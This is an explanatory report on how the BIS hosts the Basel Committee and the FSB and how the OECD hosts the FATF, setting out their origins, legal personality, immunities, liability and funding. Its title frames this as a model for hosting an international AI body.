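# How the BIS and the OECD host the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF, and what a host for an international AI body could be

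## The three standard-setters and their two hosts

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are international standard-setters for finance. Their members agree on rules and expect one another to put them into national law or practice. The Basel Committee covers the safety of banks, the FSB the stability of the financial system as a whole, and the FATF money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Many countries outside the membership follow the rules too, although no treaty created any of the three and none can issue a legally binding order.

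The officials who make up these bodies meet only a few times a year. In between, a secretariat of permanent staff prepares the meetings, papers and reviews. These staff need contracts, salaries and desks, and an older organisation supplies some or all of this. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, does so for the Basel Committee and the FSB, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in Paris, does so for the FATF. A host institution, or host, is an established organisation that gives another body offices, staff contracts, legal cover or money. A hosted body has its own members and makes its own decisions, but relies on a host for this support.

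### The BIS and the OECD

The BIS is a bank whose customers are mostly central banks. Its *Overview* of its legal basis traces it to the Hague Conference of January 1930, where governments were settling how Germany would pay reparations for the First World War. Switzerland agreed in a convention of 20 January to grant the new bank a charter, and the bank opened on 17 May. Sixteen governments signed a protocol on its immunities in 1936, and many more have joined since. Its legal status in Switzerland now rests on a 1987 headquarters agreement, the kind of agreement in which a state grants legal protection to an organisation based on its territory.

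Central banks own the BIS, and Wikipedia's article *Bank for International Settlements* puts its membership at 63 jurisdictions. The BIS earns its income by providing banking services to about 200 central banks, monetary authorities and international organisations, which use it to hold deposits, trade gold and foreign currency, and manage part of their reserves. According to the BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), its profit that year was 1,018 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, based on a basket of currencies). The profit has to maintain the bank's operations, pay its shareholders a dividend and keep its capital adequate. A host with this kind of income can pay for another body's secretariat without asking a parliament for the money.

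The OECD is a more ordinary international organisation than the BIS. Governments founded it through a convention signed in Paris in December 1960, and member governments fund it, chiefly through assessed contributions, which each member owes under an agreed scale. Some also make voluntary contributions, often for a single project. Its staff collect statistics, compare national policies and draft guidelines on most areas of economic policy. The OECD has no banking income, so a new task generally needs a government willing to pay for it.

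### How each body came to its host

The Basel Committee is the oldest of the three. In 1974 the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, disrupted currency markets. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, set up a committee on banking supervision. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* (2011), a history of the committee's early years by the economist Charles Goodhart, reproduces the mandate they gave it. The governors had discussed the solvency and liquidity of banks at their December meeting at the BIS, using a summary report that the BIS had prepared. The BIS's media release *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries* (1975) introduced a group of experts under George Blunden of the Bank of England, who would assist the governors in their own surveillance.

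The BIS was therefore the obvious host for the committee. The governors already met there and used the bank's staff to write their papers. They also had a precedent. According to a BIS chronology, the central bank governors of the European Economic Community had placed the meetings and secretariat of their own committee there in 1964.

Since then the Basel Committee has grown to 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions, according to its *Organisation and governance*. The Russian central bank is still listed, with a note that its access to all BIS services, meetings and other activities is suspended. The Committee is best known for its agreements on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The 1988 agreement set a minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, to be met by the end of 1992. According to the Committee's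 own history, virtually all countries with active international banks introduced it, whether or not they were members.

The FSB has a more deliberate origin. In October 1998, after a run of financial crises, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7) asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, whether the many authorities overseeing finance needed new structures. Tietmeyer (1999), in *Mr Tietmeyer reports on international cooperation and coordination*, found that each authority gathered information on its own part of the system and that none could assess the whole. He proposed a Financial Stability Forum, with three seats for each G7 country and one or two for each international body. A small secretariat at the BIS, with staff from the BIS and the other participating institutions, would support it. He suggested Andrew Crockett, General Manager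 of the BIS, as chairman.

The G7 accepted the plan within the month, and Crockett became the first chairman. He served in a personal capacity, as all the FSB's chairs have, but the host's chief executive still led the hosted body. In November 2008, during the global financial crisis, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) called for the Forum to admit more members, and in April 2009 the FSB succeeded it.

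The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives the FSB the tasks of looking for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinating the work of other standard-setters, writing standards where there is a gap between theirs, and reviewing how far members carry out what they have agreed. The charter's membership list, last amended in 2018, has finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union. It also includes four international financial institutions and six bodies of standard-setters and central bankers. The four institutions include the OECD and the BIS, which hosts the FSB, and the six bodies include the Basel Committee.

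The FATF began outside central banking. G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from passing their profits through banks. The FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a thirtieth-anniversary history, lists 16 founding members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission and eight other countries with a particular interest or experience in the subject. By April 1990 they had agreed 40 Recommendations on how to detect, prevent and punish money laundering. The mandate expanded to include terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. By 2019 the FATF had 38 members, two of them regional organisations, and nine regional bodies modelled on it had extended its standards to 205 jurisdictions in all.

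The OECD has hosted the FATF's secretariat since 1991–1992. The FATF's brochure for the twentieth anniversary of its Recommendations mentions this in one sentence, which adds that the FATF remains independent but gives no reason for choosing the OECD. The most likely reason is convenience, since all fifteen founding countries belonged to the OECD, which is based in Paris, where the leaders had met. The FATF's work also extends well beyond banking into criminal law and police cooperation, which suits an organisation of governments better than a bank owned by central banks. The secretariat started with three full-time staff and had about 50 people by 2019.

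### Why governments kept them informal

Tietmeyer made the plainest case for informality: "Sweeping institutional changes are not needed". He wanted a forum small enough to allow a real exchange of views and produce results within a reasonable time. All three bodies did move quickly. His report is dated 11 February 1999, and the Forum first met that April. The Basel Committee first met about two months after the governors' December meeting. The FATF completed a full set of standards nine months after the summit decision.

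A treaty can also create a body quickly. The BIS opened four months after the convention that provided for it, though that convention had only a handful of parties, and they had an urgent bill to settle. Informality probably helps more later, when a body's job or membership changes. The FATF took on terrorist financing within months of the 2001 attacks, and the Basel Committee enlarged its membership in 2009 and again in 2014. A treaty organisation might well have had to amend its founding text to make such changes, then wait for its members to ratify the amendment, often through a vote in parliament.

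Informality also suits the officials who take part, because they tend to be the ones who will apply what they agree. All three bodies decide by consensus. The FSB makes its decisions in a plenary of all its members, which consists of central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies, deputy finance ministers or people of similar rank. The Basel Committee's *Charter* calls for representatives with the authority to commit their institutions. A bank supervisor who has helped to write a capital rule can often adopt it at home under existing legal powers.

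None of this requires ratification, because the founding texts create no legal obligations. Under the Basel Committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force. The FSB's charter and the FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) contain nearly identical clauses stating that they are not intended to create legal rights or obligations. The standards become law in a country only when that country writes them into its own rules.

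The three bodies cannot legally force members to do what they have agreed, so they rely on pressure. Members submit to reviews by their peers, and the FATF also publishes the names of countries with serious gaps in their defences. In February 2010, at the G20's request, it named 28 such jurisdictions, and the anniversary brochure reports that 20 of them had already made written, high-level commitments to fix the gaps. This is the FATF's own count, and it measures commitments rather than reforms, but it suggests that a body without legal force can influence governments that never joined it.

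Governments returned to the question in 2011, when the G20 asked for the FSB to have a more enduring organisational basis, which might have led to a treaty. In its report to the Los Cabos summit, the FSB (2012) concluded that a treaty-based organisation was not an appropriate form "at this juncture". It wished to remain flexible and member-driven, and recommended a private association under Swiss law.

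A body that exists only as an informal understanding among officials cannot sign a lease, hire an economist or open a bank account. It must either acquire a legal form of its own or have a host do these things on its behalf.

### Committees and associations at the BIS

The BIS sorts the bodies it hosts into two groups. One group, described on the BIS's *Committees* page, consists of bodies that each have a BIS secretariat to prepare meetings, write background papers and publish results. These bodies have their own governance and reporting lines, and central banks and supervisors guide their agendas. They include the Basel Committee and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which sets standards for payment systems.

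The FSB is one of the hosted associations, along with the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) and the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), whose 107 members run the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. The BIS describes all three as independent, with no direct reporting links to the BIS or its member central banks. Its annual report says they also have separate legal identities.

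The Basel Committee and the FSB differ in their legal identity and lines of reporting. The Basel Committee makes its own decisions, without BIS managers running it. It reports to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which approves its charter and appoints its chair. Many of those governors lead the central banks that own the BIS, so the Committee and the BIS answer in part to the same people. The FSB answers to its own plenary and reports on its progress to the G20, in which finance ministries and heads of government carry more weight. Its separation from the BIS is still incomplete, since the BIS is a member of both the FSB and the IAIS.

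The OECD provides the FATF's secretariat, much as the BIS does for a committee, but the FATF is accountable to its own ministers. It would therefore not fit neatly into either group.

### What hosting consists of

Hosting covers several functions, and a body may depend on its host for one and manage another alone. Legal cover, which includes legal personality and immunity, comes first in most negotiations over a new body. Legal personality is the capacity to sign contracts, own property, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Immunity is protection from lawsuits and searches, which states grant to international organisations and their staff, usually together with privileges such as tax exemption. A body can have one without the other. The FSB has been a legal person since January 2013, but under the 2012 plan it was to obtain its immunities through the BIS's headquarters agreement.

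The host may pay for the secretariat out of its own income, or the members may pay assessed contributions that the host collects and spends on their behalf.

A host usually provides both staff and premises, but the organisation that employs the staff does not necessarily direct their work. Many are secondees, who work for a secretariat while still employed by a national authority or another organisation. Most of the Basel Committee's professional staff work at the BIS on temporary secondment from the Committee's members.

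A host's influence over decisions is harder to judge from a charter. The host may have a seat among the members, help choose the head of the secretariat, or have informal influence because its staff work alongside the secretariat.

Duration covers how long the arrangement lasts and what would end it. The FATF worked under fixed-term mandates for three decades, until its ministers made the mandate open-ended in April 2019. A hosted body's mandate can also run for a different period from its agreement with the host, as the FSB's does.

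| | Basel Committee (BIS) | FSB (BIS) | FATF (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cover | Acts through the BIS | Own legal personality; immunities through the BIS | Acts through the OECD |
| Money | BIS provides the secretariat | BIS, under a service agreement | Members' assessed contributions |
| Staff and premises | BIS in Basel; mostly secondees | BIS in Basel; FSB selects staff | OECD in Paris; some staff on loan |
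| Influence over decisions | BIS helps select the Secretary General | BIS is one member among many | OECD is an observer |
| Duration | No end date in charter | No end date in charter; multi-year service agreement | Open-ended since 2019 |

Legal independence from a host does not always come with financial independence. The FSB is the only one of the three with its own legal personality, but when it planned that step in 2012, it decided against a membership fee and chose to keep relying on the BIS for all its funding. The FATF's mandate creates no legal rights, but its members pay for its secretariat and its plenary decides how much each owes.

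## Legal personality, immunity and liability

Legal personality determines whom a claimant can sue, but immunity can still prevent a court from hearing the case. The Basel Committee and the FATF have no clear legal personality and work through their hosts. The FSB has had its own legal personality since 2013, so a claimant can sue it, though there is little to collect. It still relies on the BIS for its immunities.

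### Who signs and answers for the Basel Committee

Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. The clause that sets this out does not mention legal personality, but *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, states that the charter is not a treaty and that the Committee is neither an international organisation nor a legal person.

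The Basel Committee's charter says that the Chair represents the Committee externally and is its principal spokesperson, and that the Secretary General manages the money, equipment and staff allocated to the secretariat. It gives neither an express power to sign contracts for the Committee, and it is unclear whom such a contract would bind. When the secretariat needs a consultant or a software licence, the obvious party to sign is the BIS, which provides the secretariat and has full legal capacity in Switzerland. The BIS is then liable under the contract.

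On policy, the Committee answers to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which sets the general direction of its work and endorses its major decisions. A bank that objects to a rule has no standing before the Group and must deal with its own supervisor. Members may go further than a standard when they write it into national law, and where they cannot copy it literally, under the charter they should adopt the closest equivalent. A bank is therefore always bound by a national text, issued by a national authority that the bank can usually take to court.

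### What the BIS's immunity covers

The BIS's protection in Switzerland comes mainly from its headquarters agreement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et la Banque des Règlements internationaux* (1987), which the two parties amended in 2003. In Article 1, Switzerland recognises the bank's international legal personality and its legal capacity under Swiss law. Article 3 bars Swiss officials from entering any building the BIS uses for its purposes, whoever owns it, without the bank's express consent.

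The same article protects the bank's archives and all documents in its possession, wherever they are. This is probably the most useful provision for a hosted body, because the secretariats in Basel keep drafts, minutes and sometimes confidential information about particular firms. The protection depends on who holds a document, so it should cover papers at the BIS even when another body wrote them.

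Article 4 gives the BIS immunity from lawsuits, with three exceptions. The bank can waive its immunity in a particular case. A party to a banking or financial transaction with the BIS can sue over it, unless the two have agreed to arbitration. Anyone can sue for damage caused by a vehicle that belongs to the BIS or runs on its behalf. The bank's own Administrative Tribunal makes the final decision in disputes between the BIS and its staff, under a statute set by the BIS board.

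Creditors can seize the bank's property only to enforce a final judgment under one of those exceptions, or an arbitral award in a dispute between the BIS and Switzerland over the agreement. Customers' deposits with the BIS have stricter protection, and nobody can freeze or seize them without the bank's express prior consent.

A headquarters agreement with Switzerland does not bind the many other countries where the BIS keeps assets. The Brussels Protocol of 1936 helps to protect those assets, and according to the BIS, the protocol's immunities extend to assets that the bank has deposited with third parties. The hosted bodies benefit indirectly, because the protocol protects the funds from which the BIS pays for their secretariats.

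The headquarters agreement also gives BIS staff immunity for what they do, say and write in their official functions, and they keep it after they leave the bank. Non-Swiss experts on temporary missions for the bank have the same immunity during the mission. Members of the BIS board and representatives of its member central banks have immunity for official acts while they carry out their functions in Switzerland and while they travel there and back.

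None of these provisions mentions a hosted body, so it is unclear what immunity some people have when they attend its meetings. Many members of the Basel Committee and the FSB come from finance ministries or supervisory agencies, which are not BIS members. Switzerland undertakes to ease the entry and stay of anyone called to the bank in an official capacity, but this covers visas, not immunity. To claim immunity, a finance ministry official would probably have to qualify as an expert on a mission for the BIS or rely on the immunity of their own state.

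The BIS has since obtained broader terms elsewhere. Its *Host Country Agreement* with Sweden, in force since May 2021, covers an innovation centre in Stockholm. The agreement makes the BIS immune from lawsuits, except when it waives immunity or in cases involving traffic accidents and offences. It also lists the affiliated entities that share this protection, which are branches, wholly owned subsidiaries, investment funds that the BIS controls, and partly owned subsidiaries that the Swedish government approves. A body like the FSB fits none of these categories, because the BIS does not own or control it. But the list suggests that the parties to such an agreement can include other entities by naming them.

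### Why the FSB became a Swiss association

A high-level working group compared options for putting the FSB on a more enduring basis. FSB (2012) set out the resulting recommendations for the Los Cabos summit, dealing separately with the FSB's legal form and the source of its immunities.

The FSB gave no detailed reasons for choosing a Swiss association over a treaty organisation, beyond its general wish to stay flexible. Its membership may be another reason, because states and international organisations make treaties, whereas the FSB consists of individual ministries, central banks, regulators and committees. Even the modest changes of 2012 needed endorsement from the governing bodies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the OECD, each under its own legal rules. A treaty would have raised harder questions about who was joining and on whose authority.

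An association is much easier to create. Under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, a non-commercial association becomes a legal person once its written articles show that it intends to exist as one, and no parliament has to ratify them. The FSB has also treated Swiss law as allowing members without legal personality, since its list of members includes the Basel Committee, which has none.

The FSB had three options for its immunities. It could operate under the BIS's headquarters agreement, negotiate a separate agreement with Switzerland, or "go beyond this", which presumably meant a treaty. It chose the first as part of what it called a gradual approach, and committed to reviewing the choice towards the end of a five-year period.

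The FSB's plenary adopted the *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (2013) in Zurich on 28 January 2013. Under the Articles, the Chair and the Secretary General represent the association to outsiders, but may commit it legally only with the plenary's approval. Members can withdraw at any time, and the plenary can dissolve the association.

Article 9 limits the association's liability to its own assets. Members and their representatives are not responsible for its debts, so a creditor of the FSB cannot collect from the German finance ministry or the Bank of England. Under the same article, membership does not waive a member's sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from lawsuits in another state's courts, or the privileges of international institutions such as the IMF. Without this clause, a claimant might have argued that an authority had accepted ordinary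 Swiss law in full by joining a private association.

Article 10 separates the association from the FSB's policy work. The Charter governs that work, and nothing decided there is binding or creates rights or obligations under the Articles. A member can withdraw from any activity or decision that conflicts with its own legal or policy framework. The same people therefore act as the plenary of a Swiss association when they approve a budget or appoint an auditor, but under a charter with no legal force when they adopt a recommendation on bank failures.

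This separation has limits, because an association's articles govern relations between the association and its members and cannot take away a right that an outsider has under general law. If a company claimed that an FSB publication had unlawfully damaged it, the FSB could cite Article 10 to argue that it had owed the company nothing, but a court would still have to decide.

Legal personality has uses beyond contracts. The FSB founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that promotes a worldwide code for identifying the parties to financial transactions. The FSB appointed the foundation's first directors and can still appoint or remove a director, which an informal group of officials could hardly do in its own name.

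The FSB amended the annex to the Articles, which lists its members, in 2015, 2018 and 2020. Those amendments did not change the rules on liability or on non-binding policy work.

It is unclear what the five-year review decided about immunities. The FSB's *4th Annual Report* (2017) records that the FSB and the BIS board agreed in November 2016 to extend their agreement to 2023, but that agreement concerns money and services. From outside, the arrangement appears much the same, as the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* still describes the FSB as a Swiss association that the BIS hosts under a renewable agreement.

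The latest accounts also suggest that the FSB has not acquired full immunity of its own. A note in PwC's *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2025/2026* states that the FSB "may be subject to legal claims" because it is an association under Swiss law. An organisation with complete immunity from Swiss courts would have less reason to write that. The members most likely found the BIS arrangement good enough and kept it.

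If so, the FSB is only partly protected. The headquarters agreement protects the offices, files and money the FSB uses, and its staff on BIS contracts, because these belong to the BIS. But the agreement gives immunity from lawsuits to "the Bank", and it is doubtful whether a separate legal person on the same premises shares it. Legal personality may even have made the FSB easier to sue, since before 2013 a claimant would have struggled to identify a defendant.

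Tax privileges are also incomplete. The Swiss exemption covers the salaries of FSB staff whom the BIS employs, but US citizens and green card holders still owe US tax on theirs. The BIS reimburses them so that colleagues on the same pay have similar incomes after tax. These reimbursements cost CHF 1.6 million in the year to March 2026, more than a tenth of the FSB's recorded expenses.

### Swiss permission to host

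An international organisation in Switzerland cannot share its privileges with another body on its own authority. Under Article 8 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), an intergovernmental organisation or international institution needs the consent of the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs to host another international body, unless a headquarters agreement or another treaty provides otherwise. The BIS's headquarters agreement has no clause on hosting other bodies, so an arrangement like that of 2013 would ordinarily have needed the department's consent.

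The *Host State Act*, the statute under which the government issued the ordinance, lists the available privileges, including protected premises and archives, immunity from lawsuits and from the enforcement of judgments, exemption from taxes and customs duties, and exemption from Swiss social security and entry rules. Without the consent requirement, an organisation could in effect decide on its own which other bodies were beyond the reach of Swiss courts and tax offices.

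Switzerland can also grant privileges directly to bodies without a founding treaty. The ordinance allows the government to give full privileges to international courts, secretariats established under a treaty and organisations created by states. Quasi-governmental organisations get protected archives, exemption from direct and indirect taxes, and freedom to hold and move funds, but not immunity from lawsuits. "Other international bodies" may receive full privileges, but only in exceptional cases.

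Article 14 of the *Host State Act* (2007) sets four conditions for a body in this category. The body must work closely with states, or with international organisations based in Switzerland, on tasks that would normally be theirs. It must have a key role in an important area of international relations and be widely recognised internationally. The privileges must also contribute substantially to its mandate.

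The FSB would have a good case on all four conditions. It coordinates work that finance ministries and regulators would otherwise have to arrange among themselves, and the G20 relies on it. A new body would find the conditions harder to meet because it could not show wide recognition in its first year. Hosting is a way around this problem because the host already has its status. But the host state still controls access, and *Host State Ordinance* leaves open what a hosted body acquires once the ministry has consented, so the parties would be wise to put this in writing.

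### The FATF and the OECD's immunities

The FATF has not followed the FSB's example. The *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) states in paragraph 48 that it is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations. The President represents the FATF externally and takes the actions needed to achieve its objectives, but the mandate does not create a legal person on whose behalf the President could sign a contract. The OECD provides the secretariat and is the channel for the other services that members pay for, so a supplier in Paris would presumably deal with the OECD.

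The OECD has legal capacity and immunities under a supplementary protocol to its 1960 convention. How far these cover the FATF has largely to be inferred, because the FATF's mandate does not mention immunity. The FATF secretariat is at the OECD's headquarters, so protection for the premises should extend to its offices. Its staff carry out a service that the OECD has agreed to provide, so their work looks like official OECD work. A contract that the OECD signs is the OECD's own and has whatever protection OECD contracts have.

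OECD immunity fits other parts of the FATF's arrangements less well. Secretariat staff act on the instructions of the FATF's President, who comes from a member and owes a duty "entirely to the FATF". A claimant could argue that staff who follow such instructions are not performing OECD functions. The argument would probably fail as long as the OECD accepts the work as its own, so the staff's protection depends heavily on the OECD's attitude. The President and the national officials who attend plenaries do not work for the OECD, and would have to rely first on the immunity of their own governments.

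The FATF's own legal status is also open to question. Sara De Vido, in Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), analysed an earlier mandate, which carried the same disclaimer. The FATF formally lacks nearly everything that marks an international organisation. It has no treaty or binding founding text, its decisions are recommendations, and its mandate refers to "members", never "parties". But it resembles one in practice. It has a plenary, a president and a secretariat, it meets all year round, its documents are its own acts, and its reviews lead countries to change their laws.

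De Vido places the FATF among the "soft organizations", which are lawful because sovereign states chose to create them. It is less certain whether such a body can bear responsibility under international law. The disclaimer in paragraph 48 is strong evidence that it cannot if the founders' intentions decide the matter, but may count for less if the test is what the body does. By 2015 no international court had faced the question.

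### A lawsuit over a listing or a standard

The FSB publishes an annual list of global systemically important banks, those whose disorderly failure would disrupt the wider financial system. The November 2016 list had 30 banks. Listed banks must be able to absorb larger losses, which generally means holding more capital. A listed bank that believed the FSB had used faulty data might sue in Basel for its losses.

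The natural defendant is the association, a legal person based in Basel. Nothing in the BIS's headquarters agreement expressly gives the association immunity, but the FSB could argue that it operates under that agreement with Switzerland's consent. The court would have to decide this first. If the case went ahead, the FSB would probably argue that its list has no legal force and that national authorities imposed the capital requirement.

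The claimant might add the BIS as a defendant, since the BIS has far more money. The BIS would invoke its immunity, and none of the exceptions applies, because the claim over the list arises from neither a banking transaction between the two nor a traffic accident. The Secretary General and other staff on BIS contracts have immunity for their official acts. The members could rely on Article 9 of the Articles and on sovereign immunity where it applies. The claimant would also have trouble obtaining evidence, because the BIS holds the working papers on its premises.

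A bank that won a case against the FSB might be unable to collect damages. According to PwC, the FSB has no assets or liabilities, and the BIS and a few other members provide everything it uses. Its accounts do not include a balance sheet. If a legal challenge arises from the FSB's normal business, its agreement with the BIS requires the BIS only to make "reasonable efforts to support the FSB". This might include paying for lawyers, but it does not commit the BIS to paying damages. The accounts therefore describe an outflow of resources as unlikely and report no significant contingent liabilities at the end of March 2026.

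A judgment could still be useful, because a finding that the FSB had used wrong data would embarrass it and might persuade national supervisors to reconsider. In the worst case, members could dissolve the association and go back to operating under the Charter without one, as they did between 2009 and 2013.

A bank that objects to a Basel capital standard cannot sue the Basel Committee, because the Committee has no legal personality. The bank could try suing the BIS, which would claim immunity, or the Committee's individual members, but a foreign court would probably refuse to hear a claim against a central bank over its public functions. The realistic option is to sue the authority that put the standard into the bank's national law, usually on the grounds that the authority exceeded its powers or ignored the required procedure.

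A country on the FATF's list of jurisdictions with serious gaps would find it hard to challenge the listing in court. The listing may hurt the country without any new law, because foreign banks become wary of customers from there. The country could try to sue the OECD in France, but the OECD would claim immunity. It could also try to sue other governments in their own courts, where it would have to identify a legal duty that they had broken. An international court could hear the case only if the other side consented, and the FATF's recommendations are not binding. Diplomacy inside the FATF, or changing the laws that led to the listing, usually has a better chance of success.

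| | Basel Committee | FSB | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendant | No legal person of its own | Swiss association | No clear legal person of its own |
| Protection through the host | BIS immunity, with three exceptions | BIS immunity for its staff, files and offices; doubtful for the association | OECD immunity for the secretariat, by inference |
| Position of members | Answerable at home for national rules | Not liable for the association's debts; sovereign immunity preserved | Answerable at home for national rules |
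| Assets within reach | None of its own | None | None clearly its own; OECD handles the services |

The BIS has lost a case, but it concerned the bank's own shares. *Bank for International Settlements, PCA Case, Arbitration Documentation and Information* describes the tribunal that decides disputes about the bank's treaties and statutes. The tribunal dates from the Hague Agreement of 1930, and the governments of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom select its members for five-year terms. In 2001 the BIS forced its private shareholders to sell their shares back to it. Private shareholders took the dispute to the tribunal, which awarded them a higher price in 2003.

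The shareholders succeeded because the BIS's founding texts gave them a forum for their claim and a rule to base it on. A bank that objects to a capital standard has neither, because the BIS's statutes do not govern the Basel Committee's policy.

### Remedies for injured parties

A fair objection to borrowed immunity is that it leaves some parties injured by a hosted body's decision without a remedy. The host did not make the decision and cannot be sued for it. The hosted body made it, but either has no legal existence or has no money. The members acted together, and each can blame the others. A state normally considers what an international organisation does before granting it immunity, but a hosted body can gain the same protection for work that the parties to the original agreement did not foresee.

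Article 28 of Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) requires the government, when it negotiates a headquarters agreement, to make sure that the organisation provides a satisfactory way to settle contract disputes and other private-law claims. The BIS agreed to provide one in its own agreement. An unpaid supplier of a hosted secretariat should therefore have a way to pursue its claim, provided that the BIS signed the contract. A secretariat employee on a BIS contract can take an employment dispute to the BIS Administrative Tribunal.

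Under the Swiss Federal Council's agreement with the BIS, immunity exists to serve the bank's work, not for anyone's personal benefit. The BIS's President and General Manager must waive a staff member's immunity when it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the bank's interests, but they judge for themselves whether these conditions are met. If they refuse, the bank must still provide for a satisfactory settlement of the dispute.

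None of this helps much with complaints about policy. A bank on a list or a country with a poor rating has no contract with the host, and its claim may not count as a private-law dispute. The defenders' better argument is that rules take effect through national law, so a regulated firm can challenge them in its own courts. This is largely persuasive for Basel capital rules, at least in countries whose courts review regulators seriously. Firms can also influence a standard before it is adopted, because the Basel Committee's charter requires public consultation on draft standards, normally for 90 days.

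The argument is much weaker for published lists and ratings, because publication itself can cause the damage. Foreign banks can close accounts or raise their prices without any action by a national authority. The objection stands in these cases. A right to have an independent reviewer check the facts before publication would address it better than a change in immunity, because a claimant who won in court against a body without assets would still recover nothing.

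Immunity also gives the host some power over the hosted body. Only the BIS's President, General Manager or their authorised representatives can let Swiss officials into the building, even if the police want a hosted secretariat's files. The President and General Manager also decide whether a staff member who works for the FSB keeps immunity in a lawsuit. The FSB is not a party to the headquarters agreement, so Switzerland and the BIS can revise it without the FSB's consent, and either can end it with two years' notice.

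## Who pays, and what the host gives free or charges for

The FSB records costs of about 15 million Swiss francs a year, and the FATF about 15 million euros. The BIS pays almost all of the FSB's costs and also provides offices and services free. The FATF's members pay its costs, which include charges from the OECD. The BIS also supports the Basel Committee, but the BIS budget summary has no separate figure for the Committee.

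### What the BIS pays for the FSB

In the year to March 2026, the FSB received contributions worth CHF 15.211 million. The BIS provided CHF 14.932 million of this, or 98%, according to the PwC-audited accounts. The IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority provided the other CHF 279,000 by seconding staff.

These contributions never reach the FSB as cash. The BIS pays the salaries, flights and other bills itself, and the FSB records their value both as a contribution and as an expense, so the two totals always match. The FSB cannot save money in a year when its costs are low, and it would have no reserve to pay its staff if the BIS stopped doing so.

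Staff cost CHF 13.8 million, or 91% of the total. Travel came to CHF 641,000 and the audit to CHF 23,000. The BIS also carries the long-term obligations to the people it employs for the FSB. It records their future pensions as a liability, while the FSB records only the employer's pension contributions for the current year.

FSB (2025) records that contributions to the FSB rose 21%, from CHF 12.955 million in the year to March 2024 to CHF 15.642 million in the year to March 2025. Higher staff costs account for nine-tenths of the increase. The BIS paid 96% of the 2025 total. A body that depends on members' fees would have had to ask dozens of governments for the same increase.

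The FSB still needs the BIS's agreement to spend more. The two work within a five-year budget framework, and the FSB sends the BIS a proposal each year. FSB (2026) explains that a standing committee of the FSB reviews the figures and the plenary approves the FSB's budget. The BIS Board of Directors must also agree to provide the money, which it does by approving a draft budget that BIS managers prepare for the whole bank.

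### What the accounts leave out

The FSB's accounts cover only costs that the BIS or another member can attribute directly to the FSB. They include a Secretariat economist's flight, for example, but not a share of the BIS's heating bill. The BIS provides office space, meeting rooms, equipment, IT, accounting and personnel administration free of charge, and the accounts don't include a value for them. They do include the cost of professional IT services bought for the FSB's own work.

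The accounts also omit most of what national authorities contribute. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB without pay, and the FSB does not estimate the value of his time. It also does not pay the officials who represent their institutions in the plenary. National authorities pay all of these people, and the total value of their time could well be large.

The FATF relies on unpaid work in the same way. Its members supply the President, the chairs of its working groups, and experts to assess other countries. The published budgets of both bodies therefore mainly cover their secretariats, and the full cost of agreeing standards and checking that countries follow them is higher.

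### Where the BIS gets the money

Central banks can place their reserves with the BIS in accounts they can withdraw from at short notice, in fixed-term deposits, or in tradable instruments that run from one week to five years. The BIS invests this money in assets such as government securities, uses derivatives to limit its risks, and keeps the difference between what it earns and what it pays its depositors. Deposits totalled SDR 428 billion at the end of March 2026, according to the BIS's *Financial statements*.

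The bank also invests its own capital, on which it owes no interest. This portfolio was worth about SDR 33.1 billion, roughly a third of it in gold and the rest in bonds and similar assets. The bank earns smaller amounts from fees for managing customers' investments and from trading currencies and gold for them.

Together these activities produced a net profit of SDR 1,018 million in 2025/26, up from SDR 843.7 million a year earlier. The BIS also reported "total comprehensive income" of SDR 4.7 billion, but most of this reflects a higher gold price. The BIS would have to sell gold to spend that gain, so net profit is the better guide to what it can afford.

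The bank's operating expense for the year was SDR 462 million. At a rounded exchange rate of 1.1 francs to the SDR, its CHF 14.9 million for the FSB equals about SDR 13.6 million, or 2.9% of operating expense. The share ranges from 2.7% to 3.2% at rates between 1.0 and 1.2, and it stays close to 3% if the SDR 462 million excludes the bank's contributions to the FSB. The same sum is a little over 1% of net profit.

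The FSB therefore costs the BIS little, but public money ultimately covers that cost. What the BIS spends on the FSB leaves less for the central banks that own the BIS, and central banks generally pass much of their profit to their governments. No parliament votes on this spending as a separate item.

Countries outside the FSB also bear some of the cost. The BIS's members come from 63 jurisdictions, but only 25 jurisdictions have seats in the FSB, so more than half of the central banks that own the BIS give up a little income for a body in which their country has no seat. They may consider this fair, since a financial crisis in a large economy can hurt them too, but they would pay nothing if FSB members paid a membership fee instead.

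### No separate figure for the Basel Committee

The BIS divides its budget into three parts. A general expenditure budget covers running costs and investment in buildings and IT. A "direct contribution budget" supports the secretariats of the three hosted associations, the FSB, the IAIS and the IADI. The third part pays for extending the bank's premises in Basel with a second tower.

The Basel Committee receives no direct contribution. The BIS probably covers the Committee's costs from its general budget, along with those of its research, dealing rooms and other committees. The BIS states no separate figure for the Committee when it describes this budget, and it states no total for the three associations.

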